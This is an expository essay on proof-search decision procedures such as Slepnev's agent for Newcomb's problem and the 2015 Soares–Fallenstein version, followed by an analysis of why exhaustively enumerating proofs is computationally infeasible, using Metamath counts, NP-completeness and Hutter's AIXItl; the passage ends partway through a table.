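# Proof search as a decision procedure: why listing proofs is infeasible, and the case for heuristic approximations to an ideal decision theory

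## Choosing an action by searching for proofs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions, given its beliefs and wants. Most versions rank actions by what would happen if the agent took them, but they define "would" differently. One family of proposals, developed around 2010 on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it using mathematical logic. These proposals model the agent as a computer program and the world as a larger program that contains it. The agent searches for formal proofs of sentences of the form "if I output this action, the result is worth that much", then outputs the action with the highest proved worth.

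Most later work starts from the version of proof search in Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), which applies it to Newcomb's problem, an old puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands in front of a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% correct predictions has already prepared the opaque box and left, having put the million in only if it expected her to take that box alone.

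Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, ranks actions by what they cause. It recommends taking both boxes because the money is already there or it isn't, and either way the second box adds $1,000. The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave rich. At 99% accuracy, a one-boxer averages $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the puzzle rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that the predictor pays for a predicted action, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect by being predictably a one-boxer. On their account, the predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, and the model and the agent produce the same decision just as two working calculators produce the same sum.

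Slepnev took this to the limit and had the predictor run the agent itself. With the layout slightly changed, his program is:

```
def world():
    small = 1000
    big = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return big + small
    return big
```

The agent program, agent(), returns 1 for "take only the opaque box" and 2 for "take both". The world program, world(), takes no inputs and returns a utility, a number for how good the result is. It calls agent() once to make the prediction and again to make the choice. Nothing in either program is random, so both calls return the same number. The agent also has the full source code of both programs, including its own through quining, a standard programming trick that lets a program contain its own text. So the agent's only uncertainty is that it hasn't yet worked out what it will do.

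### Proofs that a machine can check

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The usual choice here is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition, multiplication and induction. PA can also express statements about programs, such as "agent() = 1", because one can encode programs and their runs as numbers.

A proof in such a system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one and takes no insight. A short program can test every line, and proof assistants such as Lean do this every day. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), an essay on how to grade mathematical proofs, treats correctness as something Lean checks automatically, and leaves people to judge whether the theorem was the right one to prove.

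In logic, "P implies Q" rules out only the case where P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. A contradiction implies everything, so a system that proves both a sentence and its negation proves every sentence it can express. Logicians call such a system inconsistent.

### The algorithm

Slepnev's agent program works like this:

1. Fix a formal system, say PA, and a maximum proof length L.
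2. Go through every possible proof of length up to L. Whenever one is a valid proof of a sentence "agent() = a implies world() = u", for any action a and any utility u, write down the pair (a, u).
3. After the last candidate, pick the pair with the largest u and return its a.

A counterfactual utility statement is a sentence of the kind in step 2. It is natural to measure L in symbols because, as Benja Fallenstein noted in a forum comment, the number of symbols, not lines, governs how long a proof takes to check or to find by exhaustive search.

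The agent always halts because it reads the source code and checks a finite number of candidate proofs, without running world() or calling itself. It therefore avoids the infinite regress that one reader worried about, in which world() contains two identical agents and each simulates the world to see what the other does, so neither finishes. If the agent finds no counterfactual utility statement, it needs a default, and Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

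On Newcomb's problem one can do the agent's work by hand. Suppose agent() = 1. Then the test "agent() == 2" fails in both places, so *big* is 1,000,000 and the program returns 1,000,000. That reasoning, written out in PA, is a proof of

agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000.

Now suppose agent() = 2. The test succeeds in both places, *big* is 0, and the program returns 0 + 1,000. So PA also proves

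agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000.

Both proofs rely only on the two places where world() calls the agent, not on the agent's internals. Action 1 has the larger utility, so the agent takes one box.

### Why false premises do no harm

The agent returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false, and the second statement is true simply because its premise is false. For the same reason, "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" is also true. An agent that relied on *true* statements of this form would have no reason to prefer one box. The search has to use what the agent can prove, and we need some assurance that it will never find a proof of the statement with the billion.

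Slepnev's argument for this starts with the winning statement, the one with the largest utility on the agent's list. Suppose its action is a and its utility is u. The agent returns a by the rule in step 3, so the statement's premise is true. If PA is consistent, world() must then return u. If it returned any other value, one could write out the program's run as a proof in PA of that value, and PA would contradict itself.

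In Newcomb's problem, this procedure leads the agent to take one box. The list contains the statement that one-boxing pays 1,000,000, so u is at least 1,000,000. The world program can't pay more than that when its two calls agree, so u is exactly 1,000,000. Two-boxing pays 1,000, so a must be 1. If the search found a proof that two-boxing pays a billion, the agent would take both boxes and world() would return 1,000. PA would then have proved a falsehood about a short computation, which can't happen if PA is consistent.

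As a commenter under the post pointed out, it also follows that the agent can't find two different utilities for the action it rejects. If it proved both that two-boxing gives 1,000 and that two-boxing gives 2,000, then two-boxing would imply a contradiction, and therefore any utility you like, so the agent would two-box. (This extra step takes a few more lines of proof, which must also fit under the limit L, though the comment doesn't mention this.) The action the agent will never take therefore looks to the agent like a coherent possibility with one definite payoff.

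The argument just given shows that the agent takes one box, but the agent can't use it to prove that agent() is not 2 and then derive that taking both boxes yields the billion. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything). PA can still prove "agent() = 1" by writing out the agent's entire run. But that run checks every candidate proof up to length L, so a proof that records it is too long to be one of the candidates. If it were short enough to leave room for a few more lines, the agent would find a proof of the billion and take both boxes, contradicting the record that it takes one.

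The thread also gives an example of an agent knowing too much about its own choice. A commenter proposed adding the maximizing rule itself as an axiom, which states that if action a leads to more utility than action b, the agent does not take b. With Newcomb's payoffs, this quickly gives "agent() is not 2". But then "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" is a theorem, since its premise is false, and the new axiom yields "agent() is not 1". The agent has to return one of the two, so the axioms contradict each other. Someone replied that the rule for turning proofs into actions must stay outside the axioms that the agent reasons from. PA can still describe the agent's code line by line, but it has no axiom stating that the search will favor the better action.

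The limit L must be large enough to include the intended proofs, which follow how the world program uses the agent's output. Including the intended proof for the best action matters most. If L admitted the proof about two-boxing but excluded the one about one-boxing, the agent would take both boxes and get 1,000. This is unlikely in this example because the two proofs are about equally long, but it is more likely in some other worlds.

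Slepnev also restricted the claim to worlds whose result depends only on what agent() returns. If world() could inspect the agent's source code or count its processor cycles, it could penalize any particular agent, so no agent program would do well in every world.

### What the definition is for

Proof search is motivated by a problem with determinism. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so it seems ill-defined to ask what "would happen" if it took another, as Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Causal decision theory answers the question with a graph of causes and effects. It removes the links from the action's causes to the action, sets the action by hand, and follows the arrows forward. But somebody has to draw that graph with the agent's action as a single node,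 which is hard when the agent is made of many transistors or runs on several machines at once. The method also changes only what is downstream of the node, so it treats the action of a copy in another room as unchanged. A proof search needs no graph. It starts from "agent() = a" and uses whatever follows, including facts about copies that nobody has labeled as copies.

Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) gives an example of an unlabeled copy. Nesov changed the world program so that the predictor calls agent2(), a program that returns the same number as agent() but need not resemble it otherwise. The intended proof must now also show that agent2() always equals agent(). Then if agent() = 1, agent2() = 1 too, so the opaque box is full and world() = 1,000,000. The length of this extra step depends on how differently the two programs are written, and nothing in the algorithm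 bounds it.

This example also shows why a simpler method fails. A commenter had asked Slepnev what his algorithm adds over replacing each call to agent() with a constant, running the program once per constant, and keeping the best. For the original world(), the answer was "Admittedly, not much", and the substitution method needs far less computation. But in Nesov's variant, substitution replaces only the visible call to agent() and leaves agent2() unchanged. Whatever agent2() returns, substituting 2 (taking both boxes) then yields 1,000 more than substituting 1. The agent therefore takes both boxes, agent2() predicts this, and the opaque box is empty.

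### Updateless decision theory and the 2015 version

The broader theory behind these programs is updateless decision theory (UDT). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has access to its own source code and a string of memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string. Roughly, an agent following UDT chooses as if it were fixing the algorithm's output everywhere that anything runs or predicts the algorithm. Dai left open how the agent should work out the consequences of a given output. According to Nesov, an unspecified "mathematical intuition module" was meant to do this. Proof search is one possible way to do it. Slepnev claimed credit only for the specific formalization and traced the ideas behind it to Nesov and Dai, and through them to Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory.

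Soares and Fallenstein later gave the proof-based version a cleaner form. They write A() for the agent program and E() for the environment, which corresponds to world() and returns one of a finite list of outcomes. Their procedure sorts the outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks for each action a in turn whether PA proves that A() = a implies that outcome, and returns the first action that passes. If no action passes, it moves down to the next outcome. If no action passes for any outcome, it returns the first action in alphabetical order.

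The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The procedure starts with the outcome 3 and finds no proof that either action leads to it. Cooperating never yields 3, and defecting doesn't either because the copy also defects. The procedure then tries the outcome 2. PA proves that cooperating leads to it, since the copy also cooperates, so the procedure returns "cooperate" without checking the outcomes 1 and 0. A causal reasoner who holds the other player's chance of cooperating fixed at p compares 2p for cooperating with 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. If both copies reason this way, each gets 1.

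This search starts from the best outcome and works down, so it can act on the first proof it finds, whereas Slepnev's agent has to finish its whole list before it can be sure that there is nothing better. However, every "no" in the 2015 procedure is a claim that no proof of any length exists, and no ordinary program can settle that in general. Soares and Fallenstein therefore assume a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. It becomes a provability oracle when applied to a program that looks for a proof and stops on finding one. They call this assumption forgivable because they intend the procedure as a definition of "the best action" and don't plan to run it.

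Even as a definition, the procedure fails when the world involves chance or when PA is too weak to prove the relevant statements. It can also give wrong answers about programs other than the one running it. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the program under study always outputs Low. PA proves that this program never outputs Med, and hence that outputting Med implies a yield of 3. This proof is called spurious because it is valid only because the program doesn't output Med. If the procedure tries Med before High, it names Med as the best choice. When an agent applies the procedure to itself, the consistency argument rules out this error, and the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove attainable.

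The 2010 algorithm needs no oracle because it has a length limit, and Slepnev described it as "implementable today in any ordinary programming language". The code is short and does halt, but it might not do so within anyone's lifetime. A commenter argued that enumerating all proofs was surely too inefficient even for a toy problem like Slepnev's version of Newcomb's, and that nobody could expect to find the optimal solution to real problems. The commenter suggested that the theory would eventually serve as background for finding practical algorithms, which would have to be heuristic, meaning quick enough to run but not guaranteed to give the best answer. Slepnev agreed that his algorithm was "completely impractical" to run. He had wanted to show that perfect knowledge of yourself doesn't stop you from considering what else you might do.

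## What it costs to list proofs one by one

Almost all of the running time of Slepnev's algorithm goes into its second step, which checks every possible proof of length up to L. The time this takes depends on how many candidates there are and how long each takes to check.

Suppose the formal system writes its proofs with b different symbols. Each position in a string allows b choices, so there are b^L strings of length L. Including all shorter strings at most doubles this count, since the total is below b^L · b/(b − 1).

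Checking one candidate takes little time by comparison. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, worked out the time for a system whose only rule is modus ponens (from P and "P implies Q", infer Q). For each line of the candidate, the checker first tests whether the line is an axiom. If it isn't, the checker looks back for an earlier line of the form "P implies this line", and then for P itself. Looking back takes time proportional to the candidate's length, L, and the number of lines is at most proportional to L, so a full check takes on the order of L² steps. The whole enumeration therefore takes about L² · b^L steps.

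With b = 2, going from L = 100 to L = 200 makes each check take four times as long, but it multiplies the number of candidates by 2^100, or about 10^30. Better hardware barely helps, because a computer a thousand times faster can search proofs only about ten symbols longer in the same time if b = 2, and two or three symbols longer if b = 16.

### Skipping the gibberish

Most strings of logical symbols are nonsense, but an enumerator can skip them by starting from the axioms and applying the inference rules, so that every candidate is at least a well-formed derivation. It is easiest to see how much this shrinks the search in propositional logic, the logic of "not" and "implies", because people have run such enumerations there and published the counts.

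Metamath, a project for computer-checked mathematics, keeps a file called pmproofs with the shortest known proofs of nearly 200 propositional theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The proofs use three axioms:

1. p → (q → p)
2. (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r))
3. (¬p → ¬q) → (q → p)

The only rule is condensed detachment, which is modus ponens combined with the most general substitution that makes the two premises fit together. This allows a compact notation in which 1, 2 and 3 stand for the axioms and D applies the rule to the two proofs written after it. For example, D11 applies axiom 1 to itself. A proof's length is its number of characters, which the project calls steps.

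There are 4^29, or about 2.9 × 10^17, strings of length 29 over these four characters. In a well-formed proof, every D is followed by two proofs, so a proof with k D's contains k + 1 axioms and has length 2k + 1, which is always odd. The number of such proofs is C(k) · 3^(k+1), where C(k) is the k-th Catalan number, which counts the ways of nesting the D's. For length 29, k is 14 and the count is about 3.8 × 10^13, so only about one string in 7,500 is well-formed. But the number of well-formed proofs still grows by a factor of nearly 3.5 for each added character, compared with 4 for all strings.

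A better enumerator also discards redundant proofs. *My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project* (Discher, 2022) describes a program that drops a proof if another of the same length or shorter reaches the same conclusion or a more general one, and builds longer proofs only from the proofs it keeps. At length 29, this left 25,589,216 candidates to examine. The inference rule didn't apply in 10,590,026 of them, another 11,549,939 were redundant, and the remaining 3,449,251 were new.

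| Length | New proofs kept | Growth over the previous length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 15,275 | 2.93 |
| 21 | 44,206 | 2.89 |
| 23 | 129,885 | 2.94 |
| 25 | 385,789 | 2.97 |
| 27 | 1,149,058 | 2.98 |
| 29 | 3,449,251 | 3.00 |

A factor of 3 for every two characters is about 1.7 per character, so pruning cuts the base from 4 to 1.7. That makes the list far shorter at length 29, but its growth is still exponential. On Discher's desktop computer, generating the candidates of length 29 took under an hour, but pruning them, by comparing their conclusions to find the less general ones, took more than 17 days.

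Discher then moved to a university computing cluster. His public page for the program, xamidi's *pmGenerator*, lists results up to length 39. Those files take up 481 gigabytes, and generating the last of them needed about 1,770 gigabytes of working memory. With most of the pruning switched off to save time, each new file was 3.69 times the size of the one before. Discher (2023) explained in *An exhaustive generator for the mmsolitaire project* that memory is the tighter limit, because the program has to compare each new proof with the whole collection, and spreading the collection over many machines would overload the network between them.

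Listing proofs up to length 39 covers little of the *Principia*. *Another contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project* (Discher, 2024) lists the shortest known proof that "if and only if" is associative, which has 1,851 steps. If the files kept growing at the same rate, the file for length 1,851 would be about 10^513 times the size of the file for length 39. A shorter proof may exist, but enumeration won't find it unless it is far shorter.

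The growth rate depends on the axioms. Discher's program has also run on systems with a single axiom, and in some of these the files grow by only 30 to 50% for every two steps, so the search got as far as 169 steps. It still reached a limit, which Discher (2025), in *An exhaustive generator to find shortest known condensed detachment proofs*, calls the system's "exhaustion barrier". This is the greatest length that current technology can search completely, and Discher notes that raising it takes exponentially more resources. For one of the single-axiom systems the barrier is a little above 43 steps, but the shortest known derivations of axioms 2 and 3 above from that system's axiom take 1,111 and 227 steps. Discher found them by compressing much longer proofs, starting with one of 2,602,085 steps for axiom 2.

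All of these counts use a notation that repeats a lemma in full each time the proof uses it. Mark Stickel of SRI International counted derivations that can cite an earlier line any number of times. Starting from a single axiom, the n-th step can combine any two of n lines, including a line with itself, which gives n² choices. So there are (n!)² derivations of n steps, or about 13 trillion for n = 10. In *Finding Very Short Proofs*, Stickel found that even with heavy pruning, each additional step typically multiplied the search by 10 to 20, and he put the practical limit at about ten steps.

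Peano arithmetic (PA) contains all of propositional logic and adds quantifiers and an infinite family of induction axioms, so an enumerator for PA has more to list. PA also has no equivalent of the truth table, which settles whether a propositional sentence is provable without a proof search.

### No proof, or only a very long one

A search for a proof of a sentence can go wrong because the sentence has no proof, because its shortest proof is enormous, or because it has a short proof but there are a vast number of failed candidates to check before finding it. These problems need different remedies, though people tend to describe them all as "too slow".

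If the sentence has no proof, an enumerator without a length limit runs forever. No program can reliably detect in advance that a proof is missing, because provability in PA is undecidable (again assuming that PA is consistent). With the limit L, the search ends, but only after it has checked every candidate, as Slepnev's agent does on every run.

In any system like PA, some provable sentences have only very long proofs, and no computable function of a sentence's length bounds how long its shortest proof can be. Suppose there were such a function f, so that every provable sentence of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. Then a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by computing f(n), checking every candidate proof up to that length, and returning "no" if none worked. Since no program can decide provability, there is no such f. So whatever computable rule an agent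 uses to set L from the length of the sentence, some provable sentences will have no proof within L.

Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, discusses the sentence "this system has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer". PA can prove this sentence for each particular n, even though it can't prove its own consistency. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than zero, and Pudlák later raised this bound to nearly n. But the sentence can be far shorter than n symbols, because a huge n can be written with a few exponents, so a sentence that fits on one line can have a shortest proof too long for any computer to store.

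The choice of formal system matters here as well. Gödel announced in 1936 that moving from PA to second-order arithmetic, which can also talk about sets of numbers, shortens the proofs of some PA theorems by more than any computable function can express. (He never published a proof. Others supplied one later.)

The intended proofs for Newcomb's problem follow a few lines of code, so this doesn't affect them, though it might affect the step in Nesov's variant showing that agent2() matches agent().

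### Short proofs that are hard to find

Suppose now that a proof of reasonable length exists. Deciding whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Here, the evidence is the proof itself. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time.

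The question is NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP translates into it. For PA, we can show this by translating satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables x1, …, xm makes a given formula true. In arithmetic, this becomes the sentence "there are numbers x1, …, xm, each 0 or 1, that make the formula true." If some assignment works, PA has a fairly short proof of the sentence, which names the assignment and evaluates the formula. If none works, the sentence is false, and PA has no proof of it, assuming PA proves only truths. So a fast way to tell whether short proofs exist would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability and every other problem in NP. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss 1995) proves that telling whether short proofs exist is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which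 has no quantifiers to help with the translation.

It matters that n counts symbols. A line can be any length, so a limit on lines leaves infinitely many candidate proofs. *The undecidability of k-provability* (Buss 1991) shows that, in a system called the sequent calculus, no algorithm can decide whether a formula has a proof within a given number of lines.

Gödel had asked about this in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann in March 1956, 15 years before anyone defined NP-completeness. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) defined φ(n) as the number of steps that the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to determine whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He stated that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, which Buss proved in the 1995 paper. If φ(n) grew no faster than n or n², Gödel wrote, machines could do all of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no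 questions except choosing the axioms, because one could pick n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

Gödel thought this "entirely possible". If brute-force trial takes N steps, then N is about b^n, so n is proportional to log N. A machine with φ(n) near n would cut the work from N to log N, and Gödel pointed out that number theory already had shortcuts that good. He asked whether testing a number for primality might have one. Three Indian computer scientists showed in 2002 that it does. According to Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, the letter came to light only around 1989, and its question about φ(n) is arguably the first formulation of P versus NP.

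Buss's 2021 talk argues against Gödel's optimism. It starts from the experience that discovering mathematical truths is hard for people and machines, even working together, and adds that some of this difficulty takes the form of questions about proofs of moderate length. Buss concludes that no machine can reliably answer such questions in time near n or n². The first premise looks weaker since November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that the company's Claude model had helped to find, as Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) recounts. But φ(n) is a worst case over all formulas, so it could still grow very fast no matter how many particular theorems are proved.

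P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* covers Claude's proof, formalized in Lean, that VP and VNP differ. These are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, and the proof doesn't carry over to P and NP themselves. Another recent result is more relevant to how long a search takes. In October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability that is still NP-complete. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that these algorithms refute the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the worst-case time for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. So it is no longer safe to assume that an NP-complete problem needs exponential time, though the time could still grow faster than any polynomial. How much time this saves in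 searching for proofs depends on how much larger a question about proofs gets when it is rewritten as 3-SAT.

An asymmetry in NP also makes the decision procedure particularly difficult. A "yes" answer has a short proof, but nobody knows of comparable evidence for a "no". In an example from Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and anyone could check its length. Researchers did not establish that no shorter trip exists until May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of computation on a single processor. An agent that wants the action with the *highest* proved utility needs the "no" answers as well, one for every better outcome it has to rule out.

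### Two algorithms that enumerate proofs by design

If a fast program for finding proofs exists, computer scientists already have it in a sense, because they can run every program side by side and check the outputs. This method is called Levin search, after Leonid Levin. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the running time. If p finds the proof, Levin search finds it too, at most 2^(l(p)) times more slowly. For a p of only 1,000 bits, that factor is about 10^301. This is one reason a proof that P equals NP might have no practical effect.

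Hutter wanted to get rid of the multiplying factor, and his way of doing it was to enumerate proofs. His algorithm starts from any program p* that solves a problem, however slowly, and looks for a faster program that provably computes the same thing. It runs three processes in parallel:

- The first gets 10% of the time. It lists all proofs in order of length, and whenever one shows that some program p is equivalent to p* and runs within a time bound t, it adds the pair (p, t) to a list.
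- The second also gets 10%. It computes the time bounds on the list for the actual input x and keeps track of the smallest.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program with the smallest bound so far, restarting with twice as much time whenever the time runs out, and prints the answer when the program finishes.

Hutter proved that for every such p, with time bound t_p, the total time on input x is at most

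5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p.

The constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. So if some program provably multiplies n × n matrices in time proportional to n² log n, Hutter's algorithm also does it in time proportional to n² log n, even if nobody knows the program or the proof. It is only five times slower, plus a constant.

The enumeration has gone into the constant. Let l be the length in bits of the proof about p. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) candidates up to that length, and each takes on the order of l² steps to check. The first process has a tenth of the time, which multiplies the cost by 10, and the schedule of the third can multiply it by another 4. This gives

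c_p = 40 · 2^(l+1) · O(l²),

which is the L² · b^L from before with b = 2. The notation O(l²) means "at most some fixed multiple of l²". If that multiple is 1 and the proof is 1,000 bits long, which is about as much text as this sentence, c_p is close to 10^309 steps. As the matrices grow, the constant eventually becomes negligible next to 5 · t_p(x), so the theorem is correct. There just aren't any matrices that big. Hutter is quite open about this. He calls the constants "tremendous" and offers the work as a warning about O() notation, which treats 10^42 as equal to O(1).

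The same construction can run an agent. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute it. AIXItl is a computable version with limits l on program length, t on computing time per decision, and l_P on proof length. Hutter set it out in 2000 in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* and in more detail in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007).

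AIXItl considers programs that output an action and an estimate of future reward. A program could be chosen because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl uses only programs that provably never overestimate their reward. To find them, it first writes out every binary string of length l_P, keeps those that are valid proofs of this property for some program, and discards programs longer than l. Then, for each decision, it runs every remaining program for t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXItl does at least as well as every admissible program within these limits, as measured by the reward estimates that can be justified.

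Setup takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, and each decision after that takes on the order of 2^l · t. Both are infeasible, but setup takes far longer because a proof about a program has to be longer than the program. With programs of up to l = 1,000 bits, proofs of up to l_P = 10,000 bits and t = 10^12 steps per program, setup takes more steps than 10^2,700 decisions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that setup dominates the total computation for any reasonable number of decisions, and attributes this to the "blind exhaustive search" for proofs. It proposes finding them with better theorem provers, which has since become much more practical.

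AIXItl enumerates proofs once and uses the results for all its later decisions. Slepnev's agent does its enumeration for a single decision. The agent's program takes no input and L is fixed in advance, so it runs in constant time, O(1), like a program that adds two and two. We can only learn how much computation it needs by plugging in an actual value for L.

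## Newcomb's problem under exhaustive proof search

A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* called proof enumeration too slow for Newcomb's problem but gave no calculation. To check the claim, we need to know how long the intended proof is and what length of proof an enumeration can reach.

### The proof in seven lines

For the world program printed earlier, this is a proof that taking one box yields the million:

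1. agent() = 1 (assumption)
2. 1 ≠ 2 (arithmetic)
3. agent() ≠ 2 (from 1 and 2)
4. big = 1000000 (the first test fails, by 3)
5. world() = big (the second test fails, by 3)
6. world() = 1000000 (from 4 and 5)
7. agent() = 1 implies world() = 1000000 (from 1 to 6, dropping the assumption)

Excluding spaces and the reasons in brackets, the seven lines have 89 characters, 31 of them in the theorem on line 7. The proof for two-boxing is much the same, except that both tests succeed and it ends with an addition. Anyone who can read the program can write either proof in a few minutes.

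But these lines rely on a reader who knows what "if" and "return" mean. PA has no such words.

### Spelling it out in arithmetic

Open-source game theory studies programs that read each other's source code before they choose an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) fully specifies a system of the kind Slepnev's agent needs. The system is PA with two extra constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and it measures the length of a proof in symbols. Apart from those constants and the usual logical signs, its language contains only 0, 1, +, · and <. A sentence about a program therefore needs a term whose value is the program's code number. To describe what the program does, it also needs a formula Run(x, y, z), which means that program x, run on input y, halts with output z.

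Run is a long formula. Textbooks write it as the statement that some number encodes a list of machine states, the list starts correctly, each state follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and the last state contains z. PA has no lists, so "encodes a list" must itself be written as a formula about remainders in division.

Even the number 1,000,000 gets bulky. As a sum of ones it takes a million ones. Repeated doubling brings this down to about 160 symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues use binary numerals for this kind of saving. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, treat place notation, in which "10" stands for ten ones and "100" for ten tens, as the original example of how mathematics compresses its statements. (Smaller payoffs would also help. Only the order of the four possible results matters to the choice, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 would do.)

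Program text takes even more symbols to write. The source code of world() has about 130 characters, so at seven bits per character its code number has more than 900 binary digits, and writing that number by repeated doubling takes over 8,000 symbols. An author could avoid this by translating world() by hand into a short formula about the output of agent(). But that formula would still have to refer to agent(), which lists and checks PA proofs, so it would contain a definition of "valid PA proof" in terms of addition and multiplication. The intended proof doesn't depend on the details of this definition, but it must include the full definition everywhere agent() appears.

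The proof must also spell out the program's steps. "The first test fails" becomes a claim about the list of machine states. Between the call to agent() and its return, that list contains the agent's entire run, which is too long for any proof within the limit L to write out. The proof therefore has to derive from the axioms a general lemma that a program called from inside another returns what it would return on its own.

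PA can certainly handle facts of this kind. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) specifies the input and output behavior of real machine code for ordinary PCs in a logic equivalent to PA. The length of the finished proof is harder to estimate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) considered an even simpler fact, that a program whose only instruction is to return "defect" does return "defect". They expected the proof to take more than 10 characters and fewer than a billion (about 200,000 pages). For a similar fact about a program that always cooperates, Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof fits within every sufficiently large length limit, but they don't calculate how large the limit must be.

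### What abbreviations hide

Mathematicians seldom meet this overhead because they abbreviate everything. A few people have counted what happens when you undo the abbreviations.

The best-known count is of the symbols in the definition of the number 1 in the set theory textbook by Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mainly French mathematicians. *The ineffable name of 1* (Mathias, 1999) reports that the definition, fully written out, has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links that show which symbols belong together. At four million symbols per book, it would fill more than a million books. *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929* (Mathias, 2002) reports that Bourbaki had suggested tens of thousands of symbols.

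The explosion comes from the way Bourbaki expresses "there is an x such that". Each x in the formula that x should satisfy is replaced with a term that contains a copy of the whole formula. In Mathias's example, a formula of 50 symbols contains x twice and y five times. Replacing x produces 150 symbols, and then replacing y produces 2,400. In the 1970 edition, Bourbaki also replaced the basic sign for an ordered pair with a definition, and the term for 1 grew to about 2.4 × 10^54 symbols. Solovay (1998) computed both numbers with a short program and sent them to Mathias, who had been claiming 2 × 10^73 for the 1970 edition.

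Most of this length comes from Bourbaki's choice of definition, though. Mathias found another definition of 1 in the same language that needs only 176 symbols and 56 links.

The second count is for the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 in Metamath's main library, which builds mathematics up from set theory. The proof rests on 2,913 earlier theorems with 26,323 steps in total. Later proofs can apply these theorems to many different formulas. If each use needed its own proof, the total would be about 7.4 × 10^28 steps. The number is so large partly because the 2 and the 4 are complex numbers here, as Metamath's *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999) explains, and a version for whole numbers depends on fewer steps.

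Anarcocap-socdem (2024), in *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, ran the count again and got 619 theorems, 12,178 steps and only 5.9 × 10^12 steps when expanded. Carneiro replied in the thread that the library now treats the basic properties of the numbers as axioms, so the count no longer includes their construction. This change accounts for most of the 10^16-fold drop. Carneiro also explained why expansion is exponential: if each theorem uses the previous one twice, the total doubles at every layer. Aksenov and colleagues found that in Mathlib, a large library for the proof assistant Lean, the typical expanded size also roughly doubles with each layer of definitions, and the largest entry expands to about 10^104 basic terms.

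These numbers don't carry straight over to PA. PA starts with whole numbers, so 2 + 2 = 4 takes only a few lines, and it can prove a lemma about all numbers once and cite it later. But bare PA can't abbreviate a formula or prove a pattern for all formulas at once, so it keeps the part of the overhead that comes from defined notions like "program" and "proof". I wouldn't trust anyone's guess about the total, because Bourbaki's guess about its own definition was too low by a factor of about a hundred million.

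### How far the enumeration gets

Suppose the formal system has only 16 symbols and a computer checks 10^18 strings per second. That is very generous, since the fastest supercomputers perform only a few times 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, and checking a string takes many operations. The number of strings grows with length as follows:

| Length | Strings up to this length | Time to check them all |
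|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 15 days |
| 25 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 43,000 years |
| 29 | 8.9 × 10^34 | 2.8 billion years |
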